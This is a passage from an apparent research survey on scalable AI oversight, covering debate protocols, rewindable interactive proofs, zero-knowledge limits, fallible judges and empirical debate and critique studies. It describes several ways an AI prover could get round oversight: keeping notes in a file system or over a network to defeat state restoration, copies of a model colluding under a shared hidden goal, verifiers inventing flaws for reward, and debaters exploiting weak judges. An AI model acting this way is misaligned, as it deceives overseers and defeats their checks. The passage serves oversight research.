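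The last row replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. Suppose the oracle squares its input and the computation queries it on 2 and then 5. An honest prover commits to a polynomial for the questions, G(z) = 3z − 1, and one for the answers, F(z) = (3z − 1)². A prover that wants to claim the second answer is 24 could replace F with 9z² − 7z + 2, which gives 4 and 24 at z = 1 and z = 2. The judge then picks a random number, say 7. The prover is committed to the question G(7) = 20 and the answer 394, but the oracle answers 400. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so one oracle question at a random point exposes the lie with near certainty if the judge has enough numbers to choose from.

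The oracle must be able to answer queries outside the original task, such as the query at 20, which the computation never made. A database owner can answer these queries by computing a suitable polynomial from all the entries. A person can't answer them, because a value such as x = 5 doesn't correspond to a plan that anyone could judge. The low-degree protocol is therefore better suited to checking a model's use of a fixed dataset than to replacing human judgment.

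### Which tasks are robust

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn isn't very meaningful. But in many important tasks, one mistake can overturn the result. *How to Avoid Debate* itself begins with such a task, checking a contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad passage changes the verdict, so the protocols for robust computations would apply only if the developer accepted a weaker standard, such as most passages being correct.

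Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes but does little for robustness. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and k people judge each one. Changing about k/2 of the 1,000k answers can flip the verdict on one passage, and with it the verdict on the contract. The computation is therefore robust to only about 0.05% of the answers changing, however large k is. Reaching 99% confidence would take about 9,200 random checks, while judging every passage once would take 1,000. They leave open whether researchers can make the idea of redundancy precise and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

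These protocols also assume that the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it. They don't apply if nobody can say how to divide a question into steps and human judgments. Finding a protocol that works for such questions is another open problem.

### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

In an October 2026 paper, Guan and colleagues found a simpler way to stop the prover from changing its answers. A developer running an AI model can save its state and restore it later, which would be impossible with a human prover. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the judge lets the prover compute its full list of answers without sending it, then saves the prover's state. The judge might ask for entry 17, restore the saved state and then ask for entry 402. The restored prover has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on that question.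 The answers therefore come from a single fixed list, even if the prover is lying.

Barnes and colleagues had used the same idea for cross-examination. Two provers who can't communicate can also replace the restored copies, but the standard conversion greatly weakens the guarantee. If a rewindable protocol asks the prover 100 questions and rejects each false claim with probability two thirds, the converted protocol is guaranteed to reject each false claim with a probability of only about 0.7%.

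The list stores the whole record of the computation in an error-correcting code, so the judge can detect an invalid record by reading a few entries. The judge then picks some of the oracle questions at random and checks the recorded answers. At 10% robustness, one run takes 18 oracle questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. Five runs take 90 questions and reduce this bound to 0.4%. After the judge reads the description of the computation once in advance, its running time depends only on the robustness and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography.

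Restoring the prover's state between questions fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the judge doesn't restore. An agent with access to a file system could write down that the judge asked about entry 17, then read the note after its state was restored and use it to choose its next answer. A network connection or a second running agent would also let it keep this information. The saved state must include the source of any random numbers the prover uses. An outside evaluator who reaches a model only through its developer's servers would have to trust the developer to restore everything.

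### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues measured the overhead of their protocol on a computation based on the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle is a network like that experiment's judge, which guesses a handwritten digit from six inked pixels. The computation queries it on many random sets of six inked pixels from the same image and accepts a proposed digit if more than half of the guesses match it. Each row below gives the median over about 50 images, with the chance of accepting a false claim below 2⁻⁴⁰. Times are multiples of the time of running the computation directly.

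| Oracle answers in the computation | Answers the judge checks | Judge's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The judge starts to save time once a computation needs about seven million oracle answers. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the experimenters computed the network's guesses in advance, and looking one up took less than a nanosecond. If each answer were a one-minute human judgment, the largest computation would take about 128 years of continuous work, but the judge would need only 80 minutes of human answers.

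The median robustness of the computation was about 31%, for which the formula above gives 77 checks at a missed-lie probability of 2⁻⁴¹. The experiment confirms that the software is practical, but it doesn't show that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images whose votes had a wide margin. They also report runs only with honest provers. They point out that a judge could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but they tested none of these. Their timings also assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, although a large model's state would have to be copied before every question.

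A second experiment measured how much prover time rewinding saves compared with hashing. It took an existing proof system for the BLAKE3 hash function, which involves no oracle, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a lower security margin, which is acceptable because a prover under the judge's control gets only one attempt, whereas a prover that works alone can retry until it finds a proof that passes.

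### Keeping the evidence private

A prover may need to convince a judge without revealing the data behind a claim. For example, a company might want to show a partner that its new drug molecule passes laboratory tests without disclosing the molecule's structure. *Zero-knowledge* proofs, in which the judge learns only that the claim is true, make this possible for ordinary computations. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no such method works for every computation with an oracle, even if the judge may spend more time than the computation takes.

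The proof uses an idealised version of the drug example. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules and 100 tests, and each molecule passes each test with probability one half. On average one molecule passes all the tests, and with probability about 37% none does. If none does, a lying prover can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed them all, and otherwise behave like an honest prover. The pretended results differ from the real ones only for that molecule, so the judge can catch the lie only by asking the laboratory about it. A sound judge must therefore also ask about the molecule when the prover is honest, which requires knowing its structure.

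This rules out even the weaker goal of keeping the judge from recovering the whole secret. The result also applies to debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest debater knows it, the protocol still can't hide it from the opponent and the judge. Robustness doesn't generally solve the problem either, because a single question about a molecule can reveal its whole structure.

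Chiesa and colleagues avoid the limit by having the oracle sign its answers cryptographically. The laboratory signs each test result, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures on results that support its claim. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the classical methods apply. If secure hash functions exist and the signer is honest, this works for every computation with an oracle and requires little work from the judge.

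They also present signatures as an alternative to debate and robustness for scalable oversight. But when the oracle is a person, that person has to answer every query in the computation and sign each answer. For a contract with 1,000 passages, the judge avoids the work, but someone still has to make 1,000 judgments. The approach saves human effort only if people can reuse the signed answers, or if a trusted machine runs a model that predicts them.

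### Judges who make mistakes

The protocols for robust computations define a correct answer by human judgments and assume that the judge performs every check correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions a language model about a claim and may get a check wrong. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim. The person accepts it when the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the permitted rounds run out.

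The guarantee requires bounds, for each round, on how often a false claim passes the check and how often the person makes a mistake. These bounds keep the probability of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the model does. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Extra checks therefore lower the chance of accepting a false claim but also give a true claim more chances to be rejected.

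Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If one of its 100 requirements fails and the organiser checks requirements at random, the organiser needs about 459 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 1%. But an organiser who wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of checks would reject 99% of good schedules after that many checks. Some tasks have much better checks. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes with probability at most one half, so five checks reduce this to about 3%. Zhang and colleagues assume figures for how demanding each task is and calculate that a person can meet the targets for both kinds of error with five such checks, but not by multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort.

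Human mistakes also affect the spot-check. If 2% of human answers differ at random from what the prover correctly predicted, an honest prover passes all 44 checks only 41% of the time. A judge could instead make 150 checks and reject the prover only at eight or more mismatches. An honest prover then fails about 1% of the time, and one who lies on 10% of the answers passes less than 1% of the time. This takes more than three times as many questions, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent.

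Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the judge in their simulations and did not measure human error rates. The answers this judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### A robust task or a truthful debater

Robustness is a property of the task, so it does not depend on the model being truthful. In a debate between two copies of a model that share the goal of getting a false answer accepted, neither will point out the other's errors, and the judge may never look at the faulty step. On a robust task, a spot-check protects the judge whatever the prover's goal. A developer who suspects that all of its models share a hidden goal therefore has a strong reason to prefer robust tasks where they are available.

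However, whether a task is robust can depend on the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. Suppose 499 of the 1,000 translations are adequate, so the model has narrowly failed. The prover can claim that the model passed by lying about only two sentences, and 44 checks catch this about 8% of the time. A judge who wrongly assumes the task is robust can therefore accept a false claim. Sensitivity-based debate avoids this by measuring the margin in Alice's answers. A judge with a single prover could take the same precaution by requiring the prover to claim at least 601 adequate translations. If the model had failed, at least 101 of those claims would be false.

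A truthful debater is much more useful when a single wrong step can change the result. In doubly-efficient debate, it can point out the one wrong calculation in a report of 1,000, and if human answers don't vary, a person then checks only that calculation. A single prover can't reduce the checking this way, because the impossibility result applies to exactly such reports. Even for robust tasks, the difference between one human answer and 44 can be large. If each answer requires a month spent assessing a 300-page safety report, 44 answers take almost four years.

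## Whether honest strategies can be learned, and what experiments found

The debate theorems prove that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training would find it. Debaters have to learn from verdicts which arguments convince the judge, and the verdict may be wrong when a debate is argued badly. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask how many wrong answers the debaters will give while they learn. They also argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies in facts it has learned, because even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. If so, how well debaters learn may matter more than the complexity class of the problems debate can solve.

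### Learning from verdicts alone

In their model, each round begins with a question x. Alice predicts the answer, 0 or 1, then she and Bob exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict by a fixed rule v. If Alice makes one argument p and Bob makes one reply r, the right answer is the only y for which

$$\exists p\ \forall r\quad v(x,p,r)=y.$$

In other words, it is the verdict Alice can secure however Bob replies. The debaters know that the judge's rule belongs to a class V, but not which rule it is. They see the judge's verdicts but never the right answers. Each wrong prediction by Alice counts as a mistake.

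Suppose every round asks the same question and there are 20 possible arguments. Either the right answer is no and the judge always says no, or the right answer is yes and the judge says yes only when a debater makes one particular argument. If Alice and Bob cooperate, they can try two arguments per round and learn the right answer within ten rounds. Until then, a verdict of no may mean only that they haven't found the argument. By predicting yes in five rounds and no in the other five, Alice makes at most five mistakes. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, because after nine verdicts of no, at least two arguments remain untried and both answers are possible. At least five of Alice's nine predictions must be the same, and those could all be wrong.

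Lechner and colleagues generalise this count to a number they call the *debate learning dimension*:

$$\mathrm{DLdim}(V,n)=\sup_{T}\ \min_{q}\ \max_{h}\ m(h,q).$$

Here n is the number of exchanges in each debate. T is a plan for choosing questions and verdicts in response to anything the debaters do, always consistent with some rule in V. A path q is one run of the game under that plan, h ranges over the answer keys that the verdicts in q leave possible, and m(h, q) counts the predictions in q that would be wrong if h were the true key. The paper proves that the resulting number is the fewest mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a deterministic strategy. In the example, this number is 5. If it is infinite, no deterministic strategy puts any limit on the mistakes.

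The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the debaters can use, and the strategy that achieves the bound searches through all such plans. A finite dimension therefore doesn't mean that ordinary training would succeed.

### An opponent who agrees too readily

Debaters who only try to limit their own losses can fail even on a tiny problem. Suppose Alice and Bob debate one yes-or-no question, and Alice can open with either of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, while the weak one leads the judge to believe Bob. Alice doesn't know the right answer or which argument is strong, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She picks one at random, keeps it as long as she wins, and discards it when she loses.

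Now suppose Bob wants to minimise his losses in the worst case, which is that Alice always has the right answer and the strong argument. He then loses every round whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with Alice. But if he always agrees and she happens to start with the wrong answer and the weak argument, the judge believes him and Alice never has a reason to change. This happens with probability 1/4, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 mistakes on average.

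Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob by his *regret* instead, which is his number of losses minus the number of rounds in which Alice gave the right answer with an unbeatable argument. They prove that

$$\text{mistakes}\le\text{Alice's regret}+\text{Bob's regret},$$

where Alice's regret is simply her number of losses. Alice makes no mistake in the rounds where she is unbeatable, and in every other round one debater suffers a loss that counts towards the right-hand side. In the example, Bob has no regret if he always disagrees. Alice then drops each bad combination after one loss and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

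The example is a stronger argument against the worst-case criterion than against rewarding debaters for winning. If Bob tried different replies to this Alice, he would soon find that disagreeing wins more rounds. A developer would also struggle to calculate Bob's regret during training, because that requires knowing when Alice's argument was unbeatable.

In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong half the time for ever. The judge reveals the right answer to one special question regardless of the arguments. Everybody knows the right answer to all the other questions, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will hold up, and against a good opponent she loses half of those rounds. Her worst-case regret is the same whether or not she remembers the judge's answer to the special question, so she counts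 as optimal even if she forgets it. She also counts as optimal if she remembers it, and then she would make at most one mistake. The theorem therefore shows that debaters can meet the criterion and still fail, but not that competition makes failure unavoidable.

Lechner and colleagues suggest developing training methods with cooperating debaters. But their cooperative debaters already share the aim of predicting correctly, while debate was originally meant to get honest answers from systems that might not have that aim. A developer who never sees the right answers can't directly reward this kind of cooperation.

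### How wrong verdicts multiply

Suppose the judge in the 20-argument example may wrongly say no up to ten times. The debaters can rule out an argument only after trying it 11 times, so ruling out all of them takes 110 rounds. If Alice again divides her predictions equally, she can make up to 55 mistakes, 50 more than if the judge made no errors. No deterministic strategy guarantees fewer than 55.

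In general, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to kd, where d is the dimension. In ordinary online learning, where the learner receives the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy for debate that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the learner and predicts by majority vote. Only one randomly chosen copy argues and receives the verdict in each round, so k wrong verdicts can affect at most k copies.

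Noise can also make learning impossible. Suppose all questions have the same unknown answer, and for each question one of the four possible exchanges leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who argue at random and predict the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if noise replaces a random third of the verdicts with wrong ones, each verdict is right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so the debaters learn nothing and are wrong half the time.

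### Equilibria in a fixed debate game

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), an earlier paper by Xinyi Chen, Elad Hazan and two co-authors, studied a simpler learning problem in which the debaters repeatedly play one game with fixed payoffs. There are too many possible arguments to list, so each debater uses an optimisation routine to search them. The paper gives efficient strategies whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Classic results in game theory imply that the debaters' average play then converges to an equilibrium.

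Convergence of the debaters' average strategies is weaker than convergence of the debaters themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, two players can keep cycling through the three moves while the average frequency of each move approaches one third. A developer normally deploys the last model from training, not an average of earlier ones. Lechner and colleagues point out that this approach also assumes the equilibrium answer is correct.

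### Hidden passages in the early experiments

Experiments can test whether the theorems' assumptions hold for particular judges and tasks, for example whether a judge checks the disputed step correctly. No experiment on a few hundred questions can confirm that debate reaches PSPACE, because a complexity class describes how the resources needed grow over infinitely many inputs. Bad results are hard to interpret because the judge, the training or the rules of the debate may be at fault. Many experiments only prompt existing models, so they provide little evidence about what training would produce.

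Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages that the debaters could see and the judge could not. The debaters were people in the first study and language models in the second. In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive.

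Consultancy was a weak baseline because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found that many of the judges' errors with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence.

As in the MNIST experiment, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A single quotation from the passage could settle a question, and the judge could have found it by reading. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

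### Critics and judges who can see the answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the hidden information and the assigned sides. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is the same procedure without the critic.

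The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and scored the judge by macro-F1. This metric weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from critic, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 | < 0.001 |
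| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 0.93 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | < 0.01 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | < 0.01 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

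The critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked its objections. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain. Those judges checked solutions much less often once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. In the theorems, the judge always checks the disputed step, so these failures don't count against the theorems. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from those of differences in general ability.

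Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. We would expect this for programs, because a critic can refute a wrong program in one move by naming an input on which it fails. Longer debates may still help with questions that have more alternations.

### Human and model judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people and several language models judge claims about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

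People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests), while accuracy with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The final percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce. Adding another group, who read debates before discussing them, gives better evidence. That group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, which was not significant on its own after correction, but the combined accuracy of 61.3% is well above chance.

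Results for model judges varied much more. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). Most of the larger judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters had little to add.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. However, the researchers had instructed the judges to hold their initial beliefs, and the pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. The result is therefore at most weak evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a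 lie.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a protocol in which two expert models work together to find the truth, much as Lechner and colleagues recommend. The comparison uses only questions on which the experts disagreed without being told to, so neither model has to defend an answer other than its own. This also excludes every question on which both experts make the same mistake.

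### From answers to critiques of critiques

If judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others compared two answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict. At the next level, participants saw two answers and two critiques before deciding.

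Each level takes more work than the one below it, so Wen and colleagues also compared each level with a vote that took the same effort. A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work, counting the two answers and two critiques it rests on. A vote among three critiques of two answers also takes five.

| Task | One answer | One critique | Vote among three critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
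| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rises at every level, as predicted. But the critique of critiques beats the equal-effort vote by only 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 64 questions is five points. Wen and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their main tables. They also tested one more level on English and mathematics, and that level beat the corresponding vote by 4.2 and 2.6 points, respectively.

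When people supervised AI systems this way, seeing the model's answers helped a great deal, but deeper critiques no longer raised accuracy consistently. On harder mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who saw two of the model's answers scored 68.8%. Adding its critiques raised this to 70.3%, and adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. Across two subjects and two models, human accuracy rose in four of the eight steps beyond the first critique and fell in the other four.

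Models did worse as critics of their own answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right verdict 55.5% of the time and Gemma2-9B only 42.3%. When both answers were wrong, the figures were 1.1% and 13.6%. Both are small models by 2026 standards, so these results may reflect the judges' limits more than the method's.

### Critiques as rewards for mathematical proofs

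In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used critiques of critiques to train a model to write mathematical proofs. A verifier model reads each proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 0, ½ or 1. Experts' scores provided the first training data. A verifier rewarded only for matching those scores could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing its flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward was the product of its scoring accuracy, the meta-verifier's rating and a format check.

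The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from it. The final results are more independent because mathematicians graded the proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't compare the model with a prover trained without the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much it contributed to these results. The system also used a lot of computation, generating 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each.

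In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier replaced the human graders. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough analyses with that score passed the meta-verifier's checks. If no analysis reported a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. The meta-verifier can reject an invented flaw but can't find one that every analysis missed, so an obfuscated argument would pass. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, all 64 will miss it 94% of the time. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, which suggests that few proofs in training had errors this well hidden.

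### Judges much weaker than the debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard, and then rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent of oversight. If an overseer has rating E_G in a game and its opponent has E_H, the overseer wins with probability

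$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judged them without seeing the source text. Each of the four datasets supplied 20 questions. On three datasets, judges with higher general ratings did better, while debaters' performance hardly changed with their general ratings. On the fourth, general ratings made little difference for judges or debaters.

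Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer. They estimated 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for games based on Mafia, hidden backdoors in code and a simulated AI escape. The debate judge would therefore be barely better than chance. Debate appears far safer than the other games only because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

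That estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range and that the steps in the chain are independent. Engels and colleagues bootstrapped the ratings to measure their uncertainty but report no uncertainty interval for the 51.7%.

### Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

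Experiments that train the debaters come closest to testing whether honest strategies can be learned. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, Alice replies, and a model judge decides who is right. According to Carro and colleagues, this is the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from an AI judge's ratings.

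In an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), a weaker model judged debates about mathematics. Training made the answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Either change can raise a debater's win rate, so a developer needs questions with known answers to tell whether the debaters have learned the honest strategy.
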